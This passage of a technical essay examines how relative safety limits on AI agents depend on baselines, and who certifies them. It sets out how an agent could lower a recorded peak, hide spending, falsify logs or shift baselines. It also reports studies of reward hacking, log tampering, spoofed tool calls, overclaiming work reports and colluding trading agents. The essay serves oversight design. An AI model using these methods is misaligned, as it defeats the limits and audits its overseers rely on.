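# Who certifies the baselines that an AI agent's relative safety limits are measured against

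## What a relative safety limit is and what its baseline needs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as placing an order, running a command or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. The people who deploy agents often set relative limits on them, which restrict a measured quantity by comparing it with a baseline. The baseline may be the highest value an account has reached, the moment a job began, the total already spent today, or human staff's score on the same work. If an agent can change its baseline, it can loosen its limit without appearing to break it.

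### Relative and absolute limits

In symbols, a relative limit is a rule of the form

g(m, b) ≤ θ

where m is the measured quantity, b is the baseline, θ is the tolerance, and g is the comparison between m and b (a difference, a ratio or a sum). An absolute limit has no b. It has the form m ≤ θ, as in "no single order above $1,000".

Trading systems often mix absolute and relative limits. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a paper on agents that bet in prediction markets, describes a module that checks every order against five constraints before submission. The caps on a single trade, on total exposure and on exposure to one event are absolute if the operator sets them in dollars. The other two are relative. A stop-loss closes a position once its loss exceeds a fixed fraction of what the position cost, and a "drawdown halt" blocks new positions when (W_max − W)/W_max passes a threshold, where W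 is the account's current value and W_max is its highest value so far.

Limits on things other than trading losses can take the same form. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) limits an agent's running time with the rule t_current − t_start ≤ τ, where the stored start time is the baseline. The fund rules in Better Regulation's *Appendix 1 Calculation of Global Exposure using the VaR methodology* (2024) cap a portfolio's value at risk (an estimate of how much it could lose over a set period, at a given confidence level) at twice that of a reference portfolio.

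People use relative limits because they scale and adapt. A 10% loss limit makes sense for an account of $10,000 or $10 million, and when the account grows, the floor rises with it and nobody has to rewrite the rule. A target tied to human performance stays reasonable when the work gets harder for everyone. But a relative limit also depends on a second number, the baseline, which somebody has to trust. An operator can keep a constant like $1,000 in read-only storage. An account's peak has to be stored where a program can update it at every new high, and anything with that write access could also record a wrong value.

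### A running example

Suppose a company runs an agent that buys supplies and trades a small investment account, under four limits.

- Loss: the account may fall at most 10% below its peak, so (b − m)/b ≤ 0.10. With a peak of $120,000, the agent has to stop below $108,000.
- Spending: the agent may spend $500 in any 24 hours. Here m is the next purchase, b is the total already spent in that window, and m + b ≤ $500. After $430 of purchases, $70 remain.
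- Time: the agent may run for two hours, so the current time minus the start time must not exceed two hours.
- Errors: the agent may make at most 5% more errors than human staff, so (m − b)/b ≤ 0.05. If staff get 40 invoices in 1,000 wrong, the agent may get 42 wrong.

Each baseline has a producer, a place where it is stored, and a certifier. The certifier is the party whose word on the baseline the enforcer accepts. The enforcer is the program or person that compares the agent with the baseline and stops the agent if it breaks the limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "certification" for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access. Certifying a baseline is narrower, because it means vouching for one number.

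A team in a hurry would probably give most of these roles to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and usually writes the log:

| Limit | Who produces the baseline | Where it sits | Who certifies it | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below peak | A harness script, using prices that the agent's tools fetch | A file in the agent's working folder | The harness | The harness, before each order |
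| $500 in 24 hours | The harness, by adding up purchases in its log | The log | The harness | The harness's purchasing tool |
| Two hours | The harness, from the machine's clock at launch | The session file | The harness | The harness's main loop |
| 5% more errors than staff | The agent, by scoring a sample of past staff work | A spreadsheet the agent can edit | The agent | A manager, who reads the agent's monthly report |

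The harness is the certifier by default, because the enforcer reads only the harness's files. Nobody in this company decided that it should have that role. If the agent can run commands on the same machine with the same permissions, it can access those files too. All four baselines are then self-reports, because the agent, or software it can alter, produces them.

Self-reports can be wrong even without tampering. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of the coding agent Codex describes $453 of charges in one day. Codex had written and launched a separate Python program that called OpenAI's paid interface under its own name. Codex's request log held none of these calls, and the user found the charges on the billing dashboard. A harness that added up purchases from such a log would have recorded zero metered spending. *APEX* (2026),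 a design for agents that pay for online services, instead calculates the daily total from settled payment records, so requests that never lead to a payment don't inflate it.

The forum post also describes a month that cost $812 despite a configured $600 limit. This was a failure of enforcement, because the limit only produced notifications. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, separates hard caps, which cut the service off, from soft caps, which send a warning email. Some limits don't even send a warning. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts a July 2025 incident in which an agent acknowledged an instruction to leave production alone, then deleted a production database during a code freeze that nothing in the software enforced. The paper also reports a similar defect in its own software and gives a useful question for finding others: "what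 test fails if I delete the enforcement?"

Current guidance largely agrees that the enforcer belongs outside the agent. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budget checks before each call, outside the agent's control loop. For options-trading agents, the checklist in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) calls for a control outside the model that applies to every order and that the agent cannot clear. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes such limits outside the language model. Even an enforcer outside the agent's reach may still read its baseline from somewhere the agent can reach.

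### Three ways to move a baseline

Record tampering means changing the stored baseline or the code that computes it. For example, the agent replaces the peak of $120,000 in the state file with $110,000. The floor drops from $108,000 to $99,000, so the agent keeps trading with an account worth $105,000 when it should have stopped.

Input tampering gives false data to a meter that still works correctly. For example, on the day the portfolio peaks, the agent's price tool returns too low a price for a rarely traded holding, so the harness script records a peak of only $110,000.

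In baseline shifting, the agent changes its behaviour to get a more convenient baseline, while all the data remain accurate. It might pass the hardest invoices to human staff, whose actual error rate then rises from 40 to 60 per 1,000. This raises the agent's own allowance from 42 errors to 63.

A digital signature shows that a record has not changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. This protects against record tampering, provided that the agent cannot use the key and the enforcer checks the signature. It protects only partly against input tampering. A broker can sign its prices so that the agent cannot alter them on the way to the meter, but the signature does not show that the prices were right, and a script that computes a peak from bad prices will sign the bad peak. A signature does not protect against baseline shifting, because every record in that case is true.

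There is direct evidence that agents interfere with measurements. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a second set. METR suggests one reason is that the model could see the entire scoring function in the second set. Harder tasks and different surrounding software are other possible reasons. When an agent edits its own harness, later versions inherit the edits, so small breaches of integrity can accumulate across runs, according to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

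METR's explanation is relevant to how much of a baseline the agent should be allowed to read. Ye and Tan let the agent query its consumption and remaining time so that it can adjust as it approaches a limit, which seems sensible for a spending total. Showing an agent the full code that scores its errors is riskier, and the benefit is harder to see.

### Which way the incentive points

Whether a false baseline helps the agent depends on g. A higher peak makes the loss limit stricter, so a peak that is too low helps the agent. For the other three limits, the errors that help it are a spending total that is too small, a start time that is too late, and a staff error rate that is too high.

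Raising a baseline can loosen one limit and tighten another. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent may put at most 20% of the account's peak value into any one holding. At a peak of $120,000, the allowance is $24,000. If the agent inflates the recorded peak to $150,000, the allowance grows to $30,000, but the loss floor rises to $135,000 and the loss limit halts the agent at once. As long as both limits use a single record of the peak, each somewhat discourages the agent from falsifying it to loosen the other. If they use separate copies, the agent can loosen both limits by lowering the peak in the loss limit's copy and raising it in the holding limit's copy.

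The performance fee guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, define a high-water mark as the highest net asset value per share or unit. Under the high-water mark model, a fund manager may charge a performance fee only on reaching a new mark. The manager therefore gains if the recorded mark is too low, as an agent under a loss limit does. Never letting the stored peak fall would help in both cases, but not when an agent's allowance grows with the peak.

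Someone who wants to stop the agent has the opposite interest and would inflate the peak to trigger the loss limit. The damage then depends on what the enforcer does after a breach. The stop-loss in *Beyond Forecasting* sells the position, while *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that a breached loss limit should halt the agent and leave its position alone. The latter paper addresses markets in which agents trade the same stock, but halting also helps when the baseline is doubtful, because a false peak then idles the agent for a while instead of forcing a sale at a bad price.

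### Hashes, signatures, logs and nonces

Most technical protections for baselines combine a few standard tools.

A hash is a short value that anyone can compute from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. If the company's auditor keeps the hash of the state file, the auditor can detect any later change by hashing the file again and comparing the two hashes.

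A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a record, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signature's value therefore depends on who can use the secret key. If the harness holds that key and the agent controls the harness, the agent can sign any record. One response to that problem is attestation, in which a machine's hardware provides signed evidence about which software the machine is running.

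A hash chain protects the order and completeness of a log. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3). Changing an early purchase therefore changes every hash after it. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the whole chain, so the chain can reveal tampering by the log's own writer only if someone else has kept a copy of a later hash.

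A transparency log, a public list that only grows, makes those outside copies routine. Its operator regularly publishes a signed hash that covers everything in the list, and outsiders keep these hashes and compare them. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, it can no longer show that the new list extends the one outsiders saw before. The log can still contain false entries, but they remain publicly visible.

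A nonce is a number used only once, normally random. It helps against rollback, which means restoring an old record whose signature is still valid. For example, last week's signed statement that the peak was $110,000 will pass a signature check for as long as the key is in use. So the enforcer sends a new nonce with each request for the peak, and the certifier signs the nonce and the answer together. A reply from last week would contain the wrong nonce. A correct nonce shows that the certifier has just answered, but not that the certifier's own storage is up to date.

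### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set a standard for judging mechanisms that enforce limits on untrusted programs. It described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The report set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because otherwise its checks can't be trusted. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to certify the system as secure.

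Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check, so it was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism did not meet the requirements either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

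In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same three requirements to AI agents and concluded that a rule in the model's prompt meets none of them. The model may ignore the rule, other text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it. They also checked agents for 116 protection mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and judged 65 missing, including all six for resource accounting. Their tests of agents' clocks found a related weakness.

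Moving the check outside the model is necessary, but Li and colleagues show that it isn't enough. In their experiments on three coding agents, a file write that the file tool blocked succeeded through the shell, the agent's command line. An agent could get around the company's $500 limit in the same way if the check is in the purchasing tool and the agent can also pay from a script.

A relative limit makes Anderson's requirements harder to meet, because the monitor depends on a number that changes while the agent runs. Even if the check itself is protected, it is not tamper-proof if it reads its peak from an editable file. The requirements have to cover the baseline's storage, the code that updates the baseline and the data used in the update. The monitor also has to require permission for resetting the spending total, just as it does for spending the money.

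## Reward tampering as a model for tampering with a baseline

Researchers studied a problem similar to baseline tampering before language-model agents became common. In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function assigns a number, the reward, to the results of an agent's actions, and training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. If the agent can change the reward function, doing so may earn more reward than doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) gives a formal account of this problem, and much of that account also applies to relative limits.

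### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t stands for the parameters of the reward function that is actually running. The designer has other parameters in mind, Θ*, and hopes that the two match. Θ_t carries a time index because users can update it and the agent may be able to change it. The agent tampers with the reward function if it breaks the conditions under which the designer expected Θ_t to match Θ*.

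Their example is a grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants the agent to collect only diamonds, so the intended reward function has two parameters, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The reward function actually in use starts wrong and rewards rocks. A user stands on one square and corrects both parameters if the agent passes. Two other squares each hold one parameter, and the agent flips its value between −1 and +1 by stepping on the square. An agent that maximises its reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it earns 3 per step, compared with 1 for a single diamond under the intended function.

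In a second version, the reward function is correct but uses only the four squares in the agent's view. Certain squares add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

The paper calls an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and the event raises the agent's reward. A designer can therefore either prevent the agent from causing the event or stop the event from raising the reward. *Hyperagents* (2026) takes the first approach in its design for a self-modifying agent system. The agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools, memory and logging, but it can't edit the evaluator or the overall budget of iterations. It could still alter a spending total computed from the log, because it can rewrite the logging.

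Everitt and colleagues mostly explore the second route. In one solution, the agent judges all future states by the parameters in force now, so a later change cannot raise its score. Its behavior depends on which parameters it assumes will guide its later actions. If it expects its later self to follow whatever parameters are then in force, it protects the current ones against every change, including corrections. In the example, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though the current parameters will guide all its later actions, it does not avoid the user or touch the parameter squares, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This result assumes that the parameters have no direct effect on the world and that the reward depends only on the world's state.

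### From rewards to baselines

The parts of this account correspond to the parts of a relative limit as follows.

| Reward tampering | Relative limit | The company's loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running parameters, Θ_t | Recorded baseline, b | The peak in the state file |
| Intended parameters, Θ* | True baseline | The account's real peak of $120,000 |
| Reward function, R | Comparison, g | (b − m)/b |
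| Link between the world and what the function sees | Data feed | The agent's price tool |
| User who corrects the parameters | Certifier | Whoever vouches for the peak |

Changing Θ_t corresponds to record tampering, and faking the view corresponds to input tampering. Baseline shifting has no direct counterpart. Everitt and colleagues exclude cases in which an agent exploits a badly specified function without altering the function or its inputs. An agent that sends hard invoices to human staff does something similar.

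The analysis of input tampering also applies to data feeds. When the agent and the reward function share one view, an agent that fakes that view loses information it may need. Separate views remove this deterrent. If the company's harness computes the peak from the same prices the agent trades on, a false price could also spoil the agent's trades. Giving the harness its own price feed is therefore an improvement only if the agent can't reach that feed.

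The analogy fails in two places. First, the parameters of a reward function should rarely change, whereas many baselines have to. Suppose the agent has spent $430 of its $500 limit and checks each planned purchase against today's total. Two purchases of $60 each look acceptable, but together they bring spending to $550. The total has to change with each purchase, while the rule for updating it stays fixed. For reward functions that learn from users, Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent should optimise the predicted output of the current learning process.

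Second, an agent always gains from more reward, but a looser limit helps it only when the limit is in the way.

### What a shifted baseline is worth

The derivation below applies standard optimisation theory to relative limits. It is an extension of the reward-tampering work, not a result from it.

Suppose the agent chooses a plan x to

maximise R(x) subject to g(m(x), b) ≤ θ

where R(x) is now the value of the whole plan. The usual method combines the goal and the limit in one expression:

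L = R(x) − λ[g(m(x), b) − θ]

The multiplier λ is never negative and measures how much the limit reduces what the agent can achieve. Economists call it a shadow price, which *Applications of a constrained mechanics methodology in economics* (2011) defines as the change in the best achievable result when the constraint loosens by one unit. In its factory example, the shadow price is the most a manager would pay for one more unit of machine time.

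Let V(b) be the best result the agent can achieve when the recorded baseline is b. For small changes in b,

dV/db = −λ · ∂g/∂b

Lowering the baseline slightly therefore gains the agent λ·∂g/∂b per unit when ∂g/∂b is positive, and raising it slightly gains λ·|∂g/∂b| per unit when ∂g/∂b is negative. For the spending limit, g = m + b and ∂g/∂b = 1, so the agent gains exactly λ for each dollar of past spending it hides. For the time limit, ∂g/∂b = −1, so the agent gains λ for each minute it postpones the recorded start. The derivative is m/b² for the loss limit and −m/b² for the error limit.

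When a limit has slack, λ is zero. *Riemannian and Lorentzian flow-cut theorems* (2017), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, derives this rule, which it calls "complementary slackness". Tightening or loosening a limit with slack does not change the best plan, so shifting its baseline gains nothing.

In the running example, the agent has $70 left to spend. If it needs only $60 of supplies, λ is zero and understating the total gains nothing. Now suppose it could use $120 of supplies, and each dollar spent brings the company a net gain of 20 cents. Then λ is 0.20, and understating the total by $50 is worth $10. Understating it by more adds nothing, because the whole order already fits within the limit.

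The loss limit works in the same way. When the account has fallen to $108,000 from its peak of $120,000, m/b² is 0.0000075. If one more percentage point of permitted loss would be worth $50 to the agent, λ is 5,000, and cutting the recorded peak by $1,000 is worth about $38. As *Duality in Optimization* (2026) explains, λ is a local slope, so the formula suits small shifts. It also suits choices the agent can adjust gradually. If the agent instead wants a single machine that costs $120, hiding spending is worth nothing until the hidden amount reaches $50, when it is worth the entire gain from the machine.

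An agent that plans ahead can have an incentive to tamper even when the account is far from the limit. Suppose the account is at $118,000, well above the floor, but there is a 10% chance that the limit will bind next month, and a lower recorded peak would then be worth $2,000. Changing the peak today has an expected value of $200, minus the expected cost of being caught. If nobody inspects the file while the account is doing well, early tampering may be the better plan, and a certifier who checks the peak only when losses mount would miss it.

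Experiments with limits show the predicted switch. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) had eight models manage simulated portfolios for 30 periods under a cap on position size. The return target rose every ten periods in one arm and stayed fixed in the other. No model broke the cap in the first ten periods. Once the rising target exceeded what permitted trades could achieve, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, but it stayed at zero under the fixed target. The agents broke the cap openly and did not falsify a baseline, so the result is evidence about when an incentive starts to matter but provides little evidence about whether an agent would choose tampering over an open breach.

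Incentives also don't explain every breach. In *EAIR* (2026), groups of customer-service agents shared a quarterly cap of $40, and each agent could approve payments of up to $20 itself. The groups exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and 47 of those breaches came from several agents making individually permitted payments. Breaches of this kind occurred in 70% of runs under mild pressure to meet targets and 87% under strong pressure. The agents could see the shared cap but often did not apply it to the next payment, so somebody has to keep a correct total even when no agent wants to cheat. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that longer tasks and unreliable tools reduced compliance with constraints, even without an adversary.

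### Decoupled approval

Everitt and colleagues analysed which agents have a reason to tamper. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to train an agent when it can influence all of its feedback. The feedback here is approval, a supervisor's score for an action that already takes the action's long-term effects into account. Each round of training has five steps:

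1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, meaning its current probabilities of choosing each action, and carries out a.
3. It separately draws a second action k from the same policy. This is the query, and the agent does not carry it out.
4. The supervisor scores k. The score reaches the agent through a channel that a may have corrupted.
5. Training makes k more or less likely according to the score.

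In ordinary training, a and k are the same action, so an action that inflates the score by tampering also receives that score. Drawing a and k independently breaks that connection.

Suppose, for example, that the correct score is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, and that tampering also adds 10 to the next score given. In ordinary training, honest work receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, if the agent currently takes each action half the time, the score for either queried action has an even chance of including the extra 10. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering averages 5. This preserves the true difference of 1, so training favours honest work.

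The proof generalises this. If δ(s, k) is the true score and c is the corruption, the observed score is δ(s, k) + c. Training multiplies that score by ∇log π(k|s), the direction of change that makes k more likely. Because a and k are independent, the corruption contributes E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)] to the expected update. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so the changes favouring different actions cancel on average.

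Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents gathered apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, and the agents could push or throw the blocks. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes. The better of the two decoupled methods tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent trained directly on true rewards. Much of the improvement came from using approval and optimising only for the immediate score, which alone cut the rate to 18% for that type of algorithm. An agent optimised in this way has no reason to create opportunities for later tampering. A trained tampering detector did not help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

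The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every query, so it fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only for queries about themselves. If tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is scoring tampering, tampering averages 5 in the example above and honest work averages 1. But honest work still scores higher if the agent tampers less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could keep its benefits when such tampering is rare, but they did not prove it, and they consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. The method also needs a supervisor whose scores are accurate.

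The lesson for baselines is to measure them at times and on cases that the agent did not choose. In the running example, a manager would draw the sample of past staff invoices at random, and the harness would read prices on a schedule the agent does not control. The error limit also requires someone other than the agent to assign the work, because if the agent decides which invoices go to staff, even a random sample of staff work will contain too many hard ones.

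The cancellation carries over to relative limits less well than the independence does. Training compares actions with one another, so an equal error in every score drops out. But a relative limit compares its result with a fixed θ, and whether an error drops out depends on g. A clock that runs five minutes ahead at both the start and the end still gives the right elapsed time, and prices that are always 10% too low still give the right percentage loss. If only the price on the day of the peak is wrong, the percentage loss is wrong too.

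### Tests on language models

Both papers predate current agents, and Uesato and colleagues asked whether their guarantees would hold when a network generalises beyond its training. Later work has tested parts of the theory on language models, mostly small or older ones.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) is the most direct test. It trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward on a summarisation task, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside score served as the reward instead, reward followed accuracy, but the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. A self-report can therefore be badly wrong even when the model gains nothing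 from the error. On arithmetic and sentiment tasks, where right answers are clear, overrating under the outside score was close to zero or negative. This suggests that an agent's count of settled payments deserves more trust than its judgement of how well staff handled an ambiguous invoice.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of older gridworlds. In one, an agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on a hidden measure of real performance, while one Qwen model scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not state the task, so part of such gaps may come from models misunderstanding it. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward in several of these worlds did not close the gap and tended to widen it.

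*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) extended the approval idea to language models. Its method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, and ignores the rewards from later steps. In one task, a model wrote tests and then wrote the program that would be measured against them, so it produced its own baseline. Ordinary training led to tests that were correct but trivially easy. With the new method, the tests were more varied and the programs did better on tests the model had not written.

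In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, although they had set up the task so that nationality predicted the right decision. They scored each summary by letting a second, frozen model decide the loan and checking the outcome, a scheme they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. An agent can therefore influence a certifier that is a separate system, if the certifier works from text the agent wrote.

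An independent judge must also be competent. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a gridworld in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the published runs, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and never with a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier, the agent still did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9%. The training runs were very short, so longer ones may close much of that gap.

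### Agents trained to respect limits

One objection is that the multiplier argument treats every limit as an obstacle to the agent. Developers also train agents to respect limits, and an agent that respects them would place no value on loosening them. Its calculated λ might be large but have no effect on what it does.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) has six agents run competing firms in a simulated coffee trade. The experimenters saw no misconduct when the firms had no hard target. They then told two rival firms that they would lose their role if they missed a revenue target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, the firms sold each other coffee at inflated prices in all three runs, which raised the revenue of both. In one run the price was about 60 times the market price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target and always refused to make such trades. Adding a single sentence that forbade fraud or warned of an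 audit also stopped them.

But good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence about another. In separate single-decision tests, Ling and colleagues found that all eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the position cap. When given only a return target, two of the same models exceeded the cap in more than 90% of their actions, which an operator who tested only for refusals would have missed.

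An agent can also respect a limit as written while moving what the limit refers to. *CoffeeBench* tried a net-income target with an accounting rule that marked leftover stock down to recent market prices. This made the circular trades rare, but the two GPT-6 Astra agents then began to move the market price. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run and sold their stock to each other at the highest price the rule would accept. Each sale booked a profit, and no stock was marked down. All the records were accurate, so this is a case of baseline shifting.

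Training an agent to respect limits is worthwhile and probably prevents a good deal of tampering. But an enforcer who receives a number such as $110,000 still can't tell from the number alone whether a careful agent recorded it, a careless one miscounted, or a dishonest one changed it.

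## What an agent's own record can prove

An enforcer who doubts a number can ask for the log behind it. In the running example, the harness would provide a list of the purchases that add up to $430, and a manager could check the sum. But the harness writes both the list and the sum, and a correct sum proves little if the list is wrong.

### Errors, omissions and fabrications

Suppose the agent has really spent $430, including $60 on printer toner, but the log adds up to $370. This could happen in three ways:

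- Honest error: the harness misreads the toner invoice and enters $0.
- Omission: the log has no entry for the toner.
- Fabrication: the log lists every purchase, plus a $60 refund that never took place.

In all three cases the enforcer allows another $130 instead of $70, so real spending can reach $560. Omissions are the hardest to find because they leave no entry to check. An auditor can compare a wrong entry with the invoice and ask the seller about a refund, but has to learn about the toner from somewhere else.

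Coding agents' reports on their own work are often wrong or incomplete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete runs, 53% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and another 27% ended with no mention of the gap. The test does not infer intent, so the false claims include careless ones. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that, across 5,115 real sessions, the final report referred to about one action in eleven.

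All three studies checked the agent's report against the harness's log of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat that log as independent because the agent does not write it. This is reasonable for studying summaries of ordinary sessions, but less safe when money or permissions depend on the log, because some agents can change it. Two of the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could rewrite their own transcripts in their most permissive mode. All three loaded a forged entry when they resumed a session and treated it as a message from the user. A spending total or permission restored from such a transcript is therefore only as reliable as the access controls on the file.

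Agents have also attacked logs outside such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they tried to fool the scorer by tampering with logs, among other ways. METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (cited by Smyth and colleagues).

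### Unaltered records and true records

The record an auditor receives is unaltered if it is identical to what the harness first wrote. It is true and complete if it matches what happened in the run. A seal, meaning a hash chain or signature that the record's writer computes, can test only whether the record has changed since it was written. If the harness left out the toner when it first wrote the record, the seal will still verify and the total will still be $370.

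*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on working agents. It ran five harnesses, three of them products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two of them research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent), on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from real production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. The models came from three different companies. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each run on all five harnesses, for 140 runs each, and GPT-5.5 was run on three, for 84 runs. Each harness attempted each task twice with each model it used, for up to seven minutes.

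A separate test added a hash chain to aider's record and made aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that met even a loose standard for an audit log. The other three kept an append-only log, and one of those had a checksum that the harness also computed. The auditor was a language model that had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework with an independently checkable record. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit excluded Claude Code because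 its source is not public. The finding is well supported for these sixteen frameworks, but it doesn't cover every agent.

Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's records, and 19 of its 28 records were missing at least one call. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

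This gap would distort a limit on attempts, such as a rule that stops an agent after five tries at a forbidden action. It would not affect a spending total, since SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused.

### What readers detect

Dai and colleagues then asked whether a careful reader could make up for the missing guarantee. Three models acted as examiners, each reading one run's record at a time, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code change. Each examiner listed the agent's steps, named the fault in the program, judged whether someone had altered the record, and quoted evidence for each answer.

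Claude Sonnet 5 identified the fault in 91% of the runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When these examiners had only the final code, none identified it in more than 17% of runs.

The models overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. A mechanical rule labelled each quoted passage by its author and counted it as corroborated if it rested on anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had filed. Gemini rated 96% of its evidence as corroborated, compared with 41% under the rule. The figures were 87% and 69% for Sonnet, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

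To test whether alterations can be detected, the researchers altered each of 115 records by removing one item, changing one (for example, from a failed test to a passed test) or adding one that never happened. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Twenty human annotators also took part. Three judged each copy, and the majority decided.

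| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Omissions called altered | Fabrications called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the records with omissions, but it also flagged many clean ones. The difference between the two rates was about 44 percentage points for both Gemini and Sonnet, so Gemini mainly had a lower threshold for suspicion. DeepSeek flagged records with omissions about as often as clean ones.

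At these rates, an auditor would get mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. If one record in 100 were altered, only about 9% of the records that Sonnet flagged would be altered ones, and about 2% of those that Gemini flagged.

The false aider records gave a similar result. When asked whether each record was faithful, Sonnet rejected 5 of 13 honest records, 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, and all 14 with the invented statement about tests. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted that statement as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who reads a log to learn the day's spending would be asking the second kind of question.

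### A second writer

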